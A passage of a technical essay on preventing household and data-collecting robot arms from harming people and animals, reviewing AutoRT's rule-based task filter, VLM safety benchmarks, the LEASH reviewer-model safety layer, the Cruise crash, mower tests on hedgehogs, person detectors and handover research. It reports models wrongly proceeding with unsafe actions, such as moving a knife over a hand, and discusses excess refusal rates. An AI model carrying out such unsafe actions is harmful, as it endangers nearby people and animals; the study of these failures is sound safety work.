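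*HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether VLMs can spot unsafe actions by household robots as they unfold. This is the right setting, but the benchmark scores whether a model recognises the action as unsafe. A model that fails to detect a toddler would therefore give the same wrong answer as one that detects the toddler but judges the action safe.

*FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested each of eight VLMs on more than 100,000 pairs of a face and a question about hiring, legal or medical matters. Every picture shows a clear face, so the benchmark does not test whether a model can tell a person from an object, but its main finding is still relevant to partial views. The models routinely answered questions that the picture could not settle, such as whether somebody was ill or qualified, and the weakest did so 99% of the time. If a photograph shows only four fingertips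 at its edge, the right answer may be "possibly a hand, can't tell". A model with the same habit would answer "glove", and the filter would get no sign of doubt.

Today's models are far stronger than CLIP and may handle most of these views well. But without a test, we can only guess how often they still fail, and even rare failures would matter for a fleet making tens of thousands of attempts.

### The Cruise crash

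An accident in San Francisco shows what can happen when a machine that recognises walking people can detect only parts of a person. On the night of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car hit her, stopped briefly, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) filed an investigation report with the California Public Utilities Commission, including a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise had hired.

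The Cruise car's software first classified her as a pedestrian about 38 seconds before the car reached her, and tracked her consistently as she crossed one street, waited at the corner and stepped into the next. Within a second of the Nissan hitting her, as she tumbled over it, the software began to classify her only intermittently. It last labelled her correctly about 0.3 seconds before the second collision. It then detected something in the space ahead and began to brake, but the car was still doing 18.6 miles per hour when it struck her. Exponent calculated that the car would have had to brake at least 0.78 seconds before contact to avoid her, which was about when she landed in the lane.

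The dragging had a different cause. The car's software used its record of nearby objects to work out where the car had been hit. The lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser pulses, had only the woman's raised leg in view, bent up and out towards the next lane, so the software placed her at the side of the car and recorded a side impact. After a side impact, the car was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in that lane, but a map error kept the software from detecting this, so the car set off again and reached 7.7 miles per hour with her underneath.

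Her feet and lower legs were in the left-hand camera's view the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. The car finally stopped because one wheel was turning out of step with the others, which the software treated as a fault.

The software was wrong about where the woman was, so this was not simply a failure to recognise a leg. Exponent concluded that the intermittent classification did not contribute to the dragging, because after a collision the software treated everything that wasn't a vehicle as a vulnerable person, whatever its label. Exponent was working for Cruise, and its scope left out the company's wider safety systems and culture. Koopman (2024), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, notes that the outside investigations excluded safety-engineering recommendations.

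Much of this doesn't apply to an arm at a kitchen counter, which is slower and can usually halt without first looking for a safe place to stop, but two of the problems do. The first is losing the label. The sensors followed the woman without trouble while she was upright, but lost track of her once she was tumbling or partly out of view. The second is misjudging position, since software that detects only part of a body has to estimate where the rest is. An arm that detects a child's fingertips on one side of a cereal box needs to allow for a forearm behind the box.

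Cruise's rule of treating every unidentified thing as a person is much harder to apply to robots that handle objects. A car doesn't need to touch anything in the road, so it loses little by avoiding whatever it can't identify. A picking robot has to touch things to do its job, and a robot sent out to gather varied data is meant to touch unfamiliar ones.

### Hedgehogs and robotic mowers

Robotic lawnmowers are the closest household example with animals. *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level* (2021) tested 18 mowers on dead hedgehogs and found that some models could injure or kill a hedgehog. *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs* (Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues, 2023) tested 19 models on hedgehogs that had died in rescue centres, mostly from infections. They weighed between 250 and 600 grams, the size of young hedgehogs that have recently left their mothers.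 Researchers laid each body on a coconut mat, usually three metres in front of the mower so that the blades reached full speed, and repeated the run with the body in up to six positions.

All but one of the mowers had to touch the hedgehog to detect it. Some models then did no harm, while others cut the animal. Smaller hedgehogs were more likely to be injured, and height predicted injury better than weight or girth. Neither the animal's position nor the mower's technical features made a clear difference. The team used the results to design a standard safety test, which it hopes the European standards body for electrical equipment will adopt.

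None of these mowers had camera vision, so the tests did not measure how well a model recognises a small animal. A gripper also does far less damage than a spinning blade. The finding about height still applies indoors, because a machine that detects animals by bumping into them does worst with the lowest ones, and a kitten or a hand flat on a worktop is also low.

The animals' behaviour would also make them harder for a camera to recognise. In *Facing Danger*, Rasmussen and colleagues put live hedgehogs in front of a mower with its blades disabled. The most common posture, in 43% of the recordings, was upright with the snout tucked in, which hides most of the face.

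## Can the vision-language model be relied on to keep people and animals out?

A VLM might identify a hedgehog with its snout tucked in even when an ordinary detector has no class for it. The detector can only choose from a fixed list of classes, but a VLM answers in free text, so it can name any species that appeared often enough in its training data and describe others as "some small animal." A team with a good enough VLM might conclude that it needs no other check.

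### The case for relying on the model

A VLM can use context from the whole image. A person detector may well report the actor on a film poster as a person, while a VLM can use the frame, the flat wall and the printed title to recognise the poster. A VLM can also infer that a lump under a blanket in a cot, with a feeding bottle beside it, is probably a child.

A VLM can also answer questions about how things relate. The worn shirt and the occupied chair were hard for AutoRT because most of its tasks came from a list of object names alone. A team could instead ask the VLM whether anyone is wearing, holding or sitting on the target. The team could also change what is off limits by adding a sentence to the prompt, such as "treat a lifelike doll as a baby", whereas a detector would need new labelled pictures and more training.

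Using one model throughout also avoids a problem in AutoRT, where a correctly named hand could be lost between the proposing and filtering calls. If a single VLM proposes tasks from a picture and checks them against the same picture, the hand is in its input at every step.

A fleet's safety depends on how often the VLM misses a person or animal, not just on whether it can recognize them. If a person or an animal is within reach in one scene in a hundred, and the VLM misses one in twenty of those scenes, it would miss nearly 40 of the 770 such scenes in AutoRT's 77,000 episodes, yet still look excellent in a demonstration.

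### How well AutoRT's rules worked

The most direct evidence comes from AutoRT, because its robots proposed their own tasks among people. Ahn and colleagues labelled all 259 tasks that the language model proposed in a sample of 64 scenes and judged 228 (88%) safe and feasible. After filtering, 200 of the remaining 214 tasks (93%) were safe and feasible. The improvement is small because the filter rejected only 17 of the 31 unsuitable tasks, a recall of 55%. It also rejected 28 acceptable tasks.

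The 55% covers both infeasible and unsafe tasks. It is a rough estimate because there were only 31 such tasks, and its standard 95% confidence interval is about 38% to 71%.

Ahn and colleagues varied the prompts for both language model calls in their five staged scenes with people, lifelike toy animals and sharp items. The deliberately unsafe prompt for proposing tasks gave the robot the role of disassembling an office and listed sample tasks such as "take hand and twist it". The table shows how many of the remaining tasks were safe.

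| Proposing prompt | No filter | Filter without rules | Filter with the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invites unsafe tasks | 13 of 49 (27%) | 11 of 43 (26%) | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| No rules | 9 of 50 (18%) | 5 of 34 (15%) | 8 of 14 (57%) |
| Constitution | 35 of 50 (70%) | 26 of 39 (67%) | 25 of 30 (83%) |

The share of safe tasks rose from 18% with no rules and no filter to 83% with the constitution in both prompts. Adding a filter without rules changed almost nothing, so the improvement came from the rules and not from having a second call.

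Ahn and colleagues print the filter's recall in the bottom-right case as 26 of 39, which must be wrong because only 15 of the 50 proposed tasks were unsafe. The other counts imply that the filter rejected 10 of those 15. This is probably a copying slip, since "26 of 39" also appears in the neighbouring cell, and it does not affect the percentage because both fractions come to 67%. The filter also rejected 10 of the 35 safe tasks.

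Ahn and colleagues do not report results for people and animals separately from results for scissors. They print the proposals for one scene, which contained scissors and a fire extinguisher. The filter with the constitution rejected nine of the ten tasks because the scissors were sharp or the extinguisher and the table were too heavy, and accepted only turning the extinguisher to check its label. The filter's failures may therefore cluster in the scenes with people and toy animals, but the published totals are also consistent with failures spread evenly across scenes.

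The word "involving" in S1 is part of the problem because it leaves room for interpretation. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a safety benchmark for language models that direct humanoid robots, uses numerical rules instead. One limits the robot to 30% of its full speed when a person is less than a metre away. This rule is much harder to interpret loosely, but it still takes effect only after something has recognised that a person is there.

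### From written scenes to pictures

AutoRT's models are several generations old, and newer ones are far better at recognizing physical danger. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested the leading models of September 2025 on the ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark. They built it from records of injuries from US emergency departments, such as that of a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. AI models turned the records into short written scenarios and video clips, and human raters supplied the correct answers.

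For each of the 319 written scenarios, the models chose the most likely kind of injury from four options. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3% accuracy. On 287 video clips of five to ten seconds, accuracy was 27 percentage points lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 points lower for GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop was smaller, but Google's own video generator made the clips, which may have helped it.

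The gap matters for a robot that looks at a room, because a written scenario already contains the words "three-year-old" and "pill", whereas a model watching a clip has to find the child and the pill. The clips weren't hopelessly ambiguous, since the team kept only those on which the raters largely agreed. But the questions presuppose that the clip shows a person and ask what might happen to them, so the gap doesn't measure how often a model overlooks somebody.

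Another part of ASIMOV-2.0 is closer to task proposal. The model receives a picture and a statement of the robot's limits, such as the heaviest weight it can lift, and must point to objects the robot may handle. Pointing to a forbidden object counts as a violation, and violation rates across 164 pictures ranged from 38.6% to 75%. These limits concern the robot's body, not living things, and the worst errors involved the shape of the gripper, which is probably harder to reason about than "don't touch people". Still, applying S1 to a photograph also requires a model to match a written rule to something visible. Jindal and colleagues found that giving the models more time to reason helped all of them.

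*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a later, broader test of sixteen models, including newer ones. Each model received a robot's task with either one image or a short sequence of images, and had to choose a response, such as going ahead, refusing, asking a question, adding a safeguard or calling for human help. A decision counted as fully correct only if the model also identified the hazard and proposed a workable next step. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, at 56.1% on single images and 61.5% on sequences.

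Much of the shortfall in those scores comes from excess caution or clumsy remedies, so they are less alarming than they look. For a fleet collecting data, the most important measure is how often the model goes ahead when it should not.

| Model | Wrongly went ahead (single image / sequence) | Held back without need (single image / sequence) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.6% / 3.4% | 49.2% / 42.1% |
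| GPT-6 Astra | 6.5% / 7.0% | 41.7% / 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5.2% / 10.2% | 47.0% / 31.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.7% / 23.2% | 1.9% / 47.4% |
| RoboBrain2.0-7B | 51.1% / 88.3% | 26.1% / 1.8% |

The leading closed models err toward refusing, which suits this job because a needless refusal wastes only one episode. The small models in the last two rows are more worrying. Both have downloadable weights, and RoboBrain was built for robots. A team that wants to run its model on the robot, to save money or avoid network delays, would consider models of about this size.

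Even the 3% to 10% in the top rows may underestimate how often a VLM would miss a person or animal. Cui and colleagues used AI-generated video and had another model, GPT-5.6, reject frames with motion blur or hidden key objects. This makes sense for a benchmark about decisions, but it removes cases such as fingertips at the edge of the picture or a cat behind a cereal box, and leaves only scenes in which a VLM has already found everything that matters.

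GPT-5.6 Sol could also make many decisions correctly from the wording of the task alone, getting 32.3% of the single-image decisions right with only the instructions, compared with 50.3% when it also had the images. A request to carry a drink past a laptop sounds risky even without an image, but "Pick up the glove" doesn't, so the text wouldn't help a robot that had mistaken a hand for a glove.

### Models at the controls

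Choosing the right answer in a test is easier than moving a robot arm safely. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let general-purpose models control robot arms directly in 92 simulated tasks and 13 tasks on a physical robot. They counted near misses, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand, as harm. Without added safeguards, harm rates ranged from 9% for Gemini 4 Argon in simulation to 77% for Grok 4.7 on the physical arm.

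In some of the tasks, a person or animal gets in the robot's way. In one, the robot has to put a dumbbell into a laundry basket, and a cat jumps into the basket while the arm is lifting. In another, Gemini 4 Argon was moving a knife toward a basket when a hand entered it. The model had a suitable view and the hazard was clear, but it kept moving the knife above the hand.

The same experiments also contain the best evidence for relying on the VLM. Two of the physical tasks involved a real person. In one, the robot had to move a cleaver around a hand, and in the other it had to pass somebody a small knife. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon never completed either task safely. In many trials the arm did not begin the manipulation, and in others it lifted before the model declined to continue. In simulation, the two OpenAI models rarely declined such tasks.

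Zhu and colleagues call this the Human-Presence Gap and treat it as a fault, because they want robots that can work alongside people. For a robot collecting data under rule S1, though, declining is the right response. The models seem to have become more careful when the hand was real, even though nobody had trained them specifically to do so.

It is less clear how far this caution extends. Both tasks combined a hand with a blade, and the hand was central to each. If a child's fingertips are just behind a sponge, there is no blade to prompt a refusal, and the hand is incidental to the task. The team also ran each physical task only once per configuration. With an extra safety layer, all four models got through the 13 tasks without harm, but 13 clean runs are compatible with a true harm rate of about one in five.

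Smaller models also did badly. GPT-6 Luna caused harm in 61% of its simulated runs and sometimes drove the arm into people. Zhu and colleagues left it out of the physical tests to protect the operators, because it had moved the real arm unpredictably in early trials. Much of this was due to poor motor control, which would not be a problem with a scripted picking program, so the 61% figure overstates the danger of using such a model only to choose tasks.

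### Google's claims and caveats

Google DeepMind has made the most direct claim about detecting people. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents a VLM that plans a robot's work and leaves the movements to a separate controller. Hansen and Xu report that the model outperforms its predecessor, ER 1.6, and other leading models on a Human Proximity benchmark, which tests how well a model detects people near the robot. They also report that it stopped a humanoid robot when someone came near and automatically restarted it once the area was clear.

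The announcement compares the models in a chart but does not describe the test cases, so it is better evidence of how the models rank than of how often ER 2 misses someone. If the benchmark tested adults walking towards a humanoid, the results would be little help in predicting whether the model notices a forearm on a worktop. The word "human" also suggests that the benchmark did not include pets.

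Hansen and Xu tested whether ER 2 could pick out the video frame in which a key event happens, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee. Its answers were off by an average of 0.96 seconds. An arm moving at a modest 25 centimetres a second would travel about 24 centimetres in that time. The test events weren't people reaching in, so this is only a hint of how quickly the model would notice a hand.

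Google DeepMind has also begun to test whether a model asks for human help when it is uncertain, as part of the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark that Parada introduces. A robot needs to do this when the picture shows four fingertips that might belong to a glove. If the model can output "possibly a hand" and the software treats that as a hand, many close-up views become much less dangerous.

Google's own documents advise against relying on any of this. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says its models are designed to stop work when people enter the robot's operating area, but that this feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". In engineering, a safety-rated device has a certified limit on how often it may fail dangerously, and no developer has published such a figure for a VLM. The same page compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, which each have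 holes but give protection when stacked.

Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, which includes any area where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Deciding whether a robot arm may close its gripper beside a toddler surely falls under that definition.

Companies write such terms partly to limit their liability, so the caveats are not evidence that ER 2 often misses people, and it may detect them very well. But a team that relied on it alone to keep a gripper away from a child would be going against the developer's terms, without a published miss rate to justify the choice.

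### Asking the model again

Having the VLM check its own answer helps less than it seems to. A VLM first converts the image into vectors, and everything it writes about the image depends on them. If four fingertips at the edge of the frame produce vectors much like those of a glove, the second answer relies on the same misleading vectors as the first. Repeating the question with some randomness mostly changes the wording. If the first answer is still in the conversation, it may also make the VLM more likely to answer "glove" again.

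AutoRT's staged scenes show something similar for rules. When the proposing prompt invited unsafe tasks, the filter with the constitution rejected 34 of the 36 unsafe tasks. When the proposing model had already applied the same constitution, the filter rejected only 10 of the 15 unsafe tasks that remained. The first pass had presumably removed the blatant cases, leaving ones that were also harder for the filter to catch. These were failures to apply rules to text, but there is no reason to expect misread images to be easier to catch.

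Asking a second question is useful if the first one caused the miss. AutoRT's VLM had to name five objects, and a cluttered counter has more than five, so the model could leave out a hand it would have recognised. Asking "Is any part of a person or an animal visible?" might detect the hand. A team would also need to try this question on scenes without people or animals, since one VLM in an earlier test answered "Human" when shown a patch of plain colour.

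Taking another picture also gives the model another chance to recognise a person or animal. The robot can move half a metre to the side, use its wrist camera or wait a few seconds for the child to move. The new picture will produce different vectors, and it may show the wrist behind the fingertips. These steps do little to help the model detect a cat asleep under a blanket.

The remaining option is to ask a different model, as Zhu and colleagues did. Their safety layer, LEASH, puts a written safety policy in the controlling model's prompt and adds a separate reviewer model. The reviewer receives the current camera images and scores the task before it starts, each action before the arm moves, and certain irreversible steps such as opening the gripper. Any score at or below a set threshold blocks the step. General-purpose models were too slow, at about 20 seconds a check, so the team used a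 "decision model", which returns a score or a choice instead of text. With it, the average task took 249 seconds instead of 245.

In simulation, GPT-6 Astra's harm rate fell from 11% to zero over 276 runs, and GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from 18% to 1.5%. Gemini 4 Argon's fell only from 9% to 6%, partly because it sometimes seemed to ignore the policy. The team did not test the policy and the reviewer separately, so these improvements can't all be attributed to the reviewer. When judging whole tasks, the reviewer blocked only about half of the unsafe requests before planning began, and the controlling model refused the rest.

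For those requests, each model caught hazards that the other missed. But many of the hazards were combinations of objects that both models could recognise, such as a phone about to go into water, so the models only had to judge the combination. If the controlling model and the reviewer both mistake a child's fingers for a glove, neither has a reason to refuse the task.

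## What do dedicated person and animal detectors add?

A person detector works from the camera image, not the VLM's description, so it may still detect a hand that the VLM has mislabeled as a glove. It gives a location and a score for each person it finds, and it is fast enough to run on every frame while the arm moves.

### Boxes, joints and outlines

Most off-the-shelf detectors draw a box around each thing they find and label it with a class from a fixed list. The best known are the YOLO models, many of which are made by Ultralytics.

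A text-prompted detector takes the list of things to find as text each time it runs, so an engineer can add "hamster" or "human hand" without retraining it. It compares regions of the picture with the phrases, much as CLIP compares a whole picture with captions, and it is probably also sensitive to wording. A team would need to test "hand", "human hand" and "someone's fingers" on its own images before trusting any of them.

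A pose detector locates joints such as wrists, elbows and knees, and a hand tracker locates knuckles and fingertips. Locating joints helps when something hides part of a body, because an elbow and a wrist on either side of a cereal box show where the forearm must be. A pose detector can do little with four fingertips at the edge of the frame, so close-up views need a hand tracker.

Segmentation labels every pixel as person or background, which gives an outline instead of a box. If somebody leans across a counter with one arm out, the box around them covers half the worktop, including mugs that aren't near them, while the outline follows the arm.

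Single systems increasingly combine these functions. *YOLO26* (2025) describes a family of models that produces boxes, outlines and body poses. The humanoid in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* uses its head camera to track points on the operator's body, hands and face, and the same camera's depth channel to measure the distance to the nearest person. The camera has no safety rating, so the robot must stop if the camera disconnects. Any detector needs the same default, because the robot would otherwise treat a missing image as an empty room.

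### What the class list leaves out

Many detectors learn from COCO, a public collection of 330,000 everyday images. *Microsoft COCO* (2014), the original paper, selected 91 categories but left 11 out of the release. Ultralytics' *COCO Dataset* lists the remaining 80, which include "person", "teddy bear" and ten animals: bird, cat, dog, horse, sheep, cow, elephant, bear, zebra and giraffe.

This list covers a zebra but not a hamster, a rabbit or a tortoise. It also has no class for a hand, so the detector can report a hand only as "person", which it must have learned from photographs that mostly show more of the body. The list does include "baseball glove", which may compete with "person" as the label for a gloved hand.

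Editing the list is not enough to add a class. In the comments below the list, one user describes repeated failed attempts to add "goat" by editing the class file and the annotations. Ultralytics also warns that a model trained only on images containing a class will detect it too often in scenes without it, so a team training a hand detector should include pictures of empty gloves and empty worktops.

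An easier remedy is to block a task whenever the detector reports a living thing, even if it names the wrong one. A fixed-class detector may well label a rabbit "cat" or "dog", and either label is enough. "Teddy bear" would not be, unless the team counts teddy bears as living things and gives up on having the robot pick them up. The software should also read the scores for all the living classes. If a curled-up cat scores 0.5 as a teddy bear and 0.3 as a cat, a program that keeps only the top label discards the cat score, which could have blocked the task.

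### Thresholds and repeated frames

Each detection has a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software ignores anything below a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms.

Khemani, Leri and colleagues (2026), in *RAMS*, accepted more false triggers to avoid missing people in road scenes. Their software switches briefly to a more accurate detector whenever the current one finds a pedestrian or cyclist. Lowering the threshold from 0.40 to 0.25 raised the share of false triggers with their smallest model from 6.3% to 8.1%. They accepted this because a false trigger uses only a moment of extra computing, while nothing later in the system can recover a missed pedestrian.

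False alarms would also waste little of a data-collecting robot's time. If a lower threshold had made a detector report a person in an extra 2% of empty scenes, AutoRT would have lost about 1,500 of its 77,000 episodes, or roughly four days out of seven months.

Using several frames adds little when neither the robot nor the hand moves, because the frames are nearly the same picture and whatever hid the hand in the first one hides it in the rest. If the misses were unrelated, a detector that misses a hand in one image out of five would miss it in five images in a row only about once in 3,000 tries.

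*Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) measured something similar with thermal images taken from the air. Giving the detector a short memory across frames cut false alarms from 0.20 to 0.11 per frame but had no clear effect on recall. Repeated frames mostly remove brief errors, such as a shadow that momentarily looks like a person, though they also help when a person moves or an image blurs.

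Software that requires a detection in three frames out of five will produce fewer false alarms but miss a hand that shows up in only two, so a detection in one frame should be enough to block a task.

### Blocking the scene or blocking the target

A scene veto blocks every task while any living being is in view, whereas a target veto blocks only tasks whose planned grasp or path comes within a set margin of a living being's outline.

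The target veto needs positions in space, so the software combines the outline with a depth camera, which measures the distance to each pixel. Let B be the set of points that belong to living beings, and G the set of points that the gripper and arm will pass through. The software blocks the task if

min ‖g − b‖ < d, over all g in G and all b in B

Here ‖g − b‖ is the straight-line distance between two points, and d is the margin. The task goes ahead only if the smallest such distance along the movement is at least d.

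Suppose a mug stands on the counter with its centre at (0, 0), measured in centimetres. The gripper will come straight down with its two fingers at (−3.5, 0) and (3.5, 0). The child's nearest fingertip is at (12, 4), at the same height, and the margin is 10 cm. The child's fingertip is √(12² + 4²), or about 12.6 cm, from the mug's centre, so a rule that checks only the grasp point would allow the task. But it is only √(8.5² + 4²), or about 9.4 cm, from the nearer gripper finger, so the full rule blocks the task.

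The margin has to cover errors in the depth reading, parts of the body that are out of sight, and movement. A hand moving at half a metre per second travels 10 cm in a fifth of a second.

| Situation | Scene veto | Target veto |
|---|---|---|
| Child's hand 5 cm from the mug | Blocks | Blocks |
| Adult on the far side of the room | Blocks without need | Allows |
| Sleeve with an arm in it | Blocks | Blocks |
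| Occupied chair, gripped by a leg | Blocks | May allow |
| Child just outside the picture | Allows | Allows |
| Cat that the detector misses | Allows | Allows |

The target veto as written can miss an occupied chair, because the gripper can stay well clear of the sitter and still pull the seat from under them. A blanket with a kitten asleep at the far end poses the same problem. Adding everything that will move with the gripper to G solves this for the chair, because the software then also measures the distance from the target object's outline. It works less well for the blanket, whose far end may be under a cushion.

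The scene veto is harder to get wrong than the target veto because it needs no depth, outline or plan of the arm's movement, and a foot showing under the table is enough to trigger it. It also fixes the flaw in AutoRT that let the robot reach for a sponge beside a correctly named hand. It would work even when a learned controller moves the arm. Such a controller has no full path to check in advance, so the target veto has to run again before every small movement.

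A scene veto reduces the work a robot gets done. Ahn and colleagues do not report how often people were in view, but if it was three scenes in ten, a veto would have blocked about 23,000 episodes. Their robot could have driven elsewhere and lost only travel time, but a robot in a family's living room may have no empty place to go.

A compromise is to veto the scene only when a person or animal is within the arm's reach plus the distance a person could cover before the robot stops. The adult across the room would then no longer block every task. But this requires an accurate depth reading, which may be missing on dark clothing because the fabric can absorb the camera's infrared light.

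### Taking things from people's hands

The target veto is most advanced in research on handovers, in which a robot takes an object from a person. The gripper has to close within centimetres of the person's fingers, so these systems account for the hand's position when choosing a grasp.

*Object-Independent Human-to-Robot Handovers using Real Time Robotic Vision* (Rosenberger, Cosgun and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that ran two segmentation models side by side. One outlined body parts such as the torso and forearm, but was unreliable for fingers wrapped around an object. The other was trained on video from head-worn cameras and could mark a single fingertip. It also marked other bare skin, which the team considered useful. The software then deleted every candidate grasp on a marked pixel or within five pixels of one. At half a metre, five pixels cover about half a centimetre. That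 margin protects a cooperative adult from a pinch but is much too small for a child who hasn't noticed the robot.

Four of the system's developers handed the robot 13 objects over 520 trials. The robot took the object in 81.9% of trials. An observer stopped it as a precaution in 5.8%, or about 30 trials, usually because the person had moved the object after the robot set off. The software set the grasp point at the start and did not update it, as in AutoRT's picking program. It could abort if a body part came too close, but the camera on the gripper could not measure depth closer than 10.5 cm.

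Yang, Paxton and colleagues (2020), in *Reactive Human-to-Robot Handovers of Arbitrary Objects*, updated the robot's grasp continuously as the person moved. They mounted a camera beside the robot, kept only the points within 20 cm of the palm, and labelled each one as hand or object. They discarded grasps that collided with hand points. When six lab members each handed over ten household objects, the robot never touched a hand.

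Some attempts failed because the model mistook the object for part of the hand, so the robot found no grasp and did not move. The opposite error is dangerous because the software treats every nearby point not marked as hand as part of the object, so the robot could try to grasp an unmarked fingertip. A robot collecting data would do better to treat everything close to a detected hand as part of the hand.

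The hand model labelled 99.7% of pixels correctly, but its outlines overlapped the reference outlines by only 68%, averaged over two classes, hand and background. Background fills most of the picture and must have scored close to 100%, so the overlap for hands alone was only about 36%. Some of the mismatch is due to the reference outlines, which Yang and colleagues generated automatically. Even so, overlap on hands is the score to use when choosing a model for a target veto, not pixel accuracy.

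Later work varies in how it keeps the hand safe. *Learning human-to-robot handovers through 3D scene reconstruction* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) used a rule close to the formula above, discarding any grasp with a point of the hand within 10 cm. The rule was applied only when generating examples to train a controller, and nothing enforced it when the real robot moved. In the tests, four people stood still and held six objects by the lower half. Every successful grasp was safe for five of the objects, but only 84% were safe for a blackboard eraser, perhaps because a hand covers so much of it. A controller that has learned to avoid hands does not replace a check that runs during the grasp.

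Faris, Tadeja and Forni (2025), in *A Virtual Mechanical Interaction Layer Enables Resilient Human-to-Robot Object Handovers*, built the protection into the controller. Simulated springs pull the gripper towards the object, and a repulsive region in front of the hand pushes the gripper away. The gripper starts to close only when the hand is moving slower than 5 cm per second, and it reopens and backs off if the hand moves again before the grasp is complete. In a study with 16 people, 98% of handovers succeeded. However, each person wore a headset that tracked their hand, and the team left out runs in which the tracking failed. The result shows that the control method works when the robot has the hand's position, but finding that position is the hard part for a robot that proposes its own tasks.

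*Multimodal Adversarial Quality Policy for Safe Grasping* (2026) tests a situation closer to the counter scene, with loose objects in front of the robot and a hand moving among them. The robot had to shift its planned grasp away from the hand, then back, then away again. It completed the sequence in 21 of 25 attempts with one version of the method and 23 of 25 with another.

The people in the handover studies knew that a robot was about to reach for their hand, and none of them were toddlers grabbing at the gripper. A robot collecting data can also take the easier option of leaving alone anything a person is holding, which handover systems can't do.

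### Posters, dolls and mirrors

A detector trained on photographs may not distinguish a printed person from a real one, because every person in its training data was a flat image. Film posters, television screens, mannequins and dolls can all cause false alarms. A brief false alarm wastes one episode, but a poster beside the coffee machine could block every task there for months, and the simplest fix is to take it down.

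Depth data can distinguish a person from a picture of one on a poster or screen, because the picture's points lie on a single plane while a person stands out from the wall. The software has to check each detection separately, because marking the poster's location as permanently safe would make it ignore anyone who stands in front of the poster.

Dolls and mannequins are solid, so depth does not help tell them from people, but they are usually at room temperature. *Safe-Night VLA* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave a robot arm a low-cost thermal camera alongside its colour and depth cameras. The tasks included picking the hot one of two identical water bottles and digging a warm chicken wing out from under half a centimetre of cat litter. The thermal camera detected the wing's heat after it had spread to the surface. A cat under a thin blanket might show in the same way, though it is cooler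 than the 50 °C wing and a blanket insulates well. The tests did not include people or live animals.

Another of their tasks was to touch a box and not its reflection. Ordinary glass blocks most of the infrared radiation that thermal cameras pick up, so the reflection largely disappears from the thermal image. For a target veto, this could remove the false detection of a person behind a mirror. For a scene veto, detecting the reflection is correct, because the person it shows is somewhere in the room.

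Yu and colleagues point out that thermal contrast vanishes when the target and its surroundings are at the same temperature. This nearly happens in a hot summer kitchen, and a tortoise is about as warm as the floor it sits on. Thick gloves hide a hand's warmth. Some objects also look warm, such as a laptop, a mug of tea or a recently vacated chair. Finding people in thermal images is also difficult in general. YOLO11n, a small standard detector, found 54.5% of the people in the aerial tests, although people seen from the air are much smaller than a hand on a worktop.

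Letting a cold reading cancel a detection is risky, because a child in a snowsuit would then count as a mannequin. The thermal camera can safely add vetoes, but it should remove one only when the depth camera also shows a flat picture. Dolls would still trigger vetoes, so the team can put them in a cupboard.

### Recall and speed on a robot's computer

Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. Ultralytics timed its YOLO26 models on NVIDIA's Jetson boards, small computers that many robots carry. These are the times per image with the fastest software and half-precision numbers, which cost almost no accuracy:

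| Board | Smallest model (YOLO26n) | Largest model (YOLO26x) |
|---|---|---|
| Orin Nano Super | 4.6 ms | 32.6 ms |
| Orin NX 16GB | 4.1 ms | 26.8 ms |
| AGX Orin 64GB | 2.6 ms | 13.5 ms |
| AGX Thor | 1.4 ms | 5.2 ms |

The largest model scores 57.5 on COCO's standard accuracy measure, and the smallest scores 40.9. Even on the slowest board, an arm moving at 25 centimetres a second travels less than a centimetre while the largest model processes an image. This processing time doesn't include preparing the image or reading the results.

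Recall is a bigger problem. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) compared two detectors fine-tuned to find people and faces in 13,537 images. YOLO26x reached an average recall of 62.2% for people at 76 frames a second, compared with 38.0% at 51 frames a second for the older YOLOv8x. Loose boxes also lower average recall, because it averages recall over increasingly strict requirements for how well a box fits. A scene veto only needs a person to be located roughly, and the share of people the model located at least that well must be higher than its average recall.

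*Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (2026) placed simulated people in identical scenes, changed only their poses, and found that a person detector had lower recall for unusual poses. People in these poses were shorter in the image, but that did not fully explain the drop.

Khemani and colleagues ran three sizes of YOLOv8 on street images, giving the smaller models smaller images. From smallest to largest, the models detected a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user in 24%, 41% and 59% of the images that contained one. On a heavily loaded Jetson Orin, software that switched between the models averaged 3.4 milliseconds an image by using the smallest one about 99% of the time. It could switch to a better model only after the current one had found somebody, so nothing triggered a switch in the 76% of images where the smallest model missed the person. A robot that saves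 power this way therefore has roughly the recall of its smallest model.

Like other results from street images, these percentages do not predict results at a kitchen counter. The lesson about load still applies, because a robot's computer may also have to run the arm's controller and other models. Khemani and colleagues report that on a laptop processor, a medium-sized detector that needed 448 milliseconds per image at idle could take more than 1,500 under bursts of load. A team should time its detector with everything else running, and have the arm stop if a result arrives late.

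## What can presence and contact sensors catch that cameras miss?

Even a detector that runs on time can only use what its camera captures. In the counter scene, the camera captures the child's hand, but the child's legs are probably on the floor, close to the robot's base. A sensor monitoring that patch of floor would detect the legs, however the VLM classified the hand.

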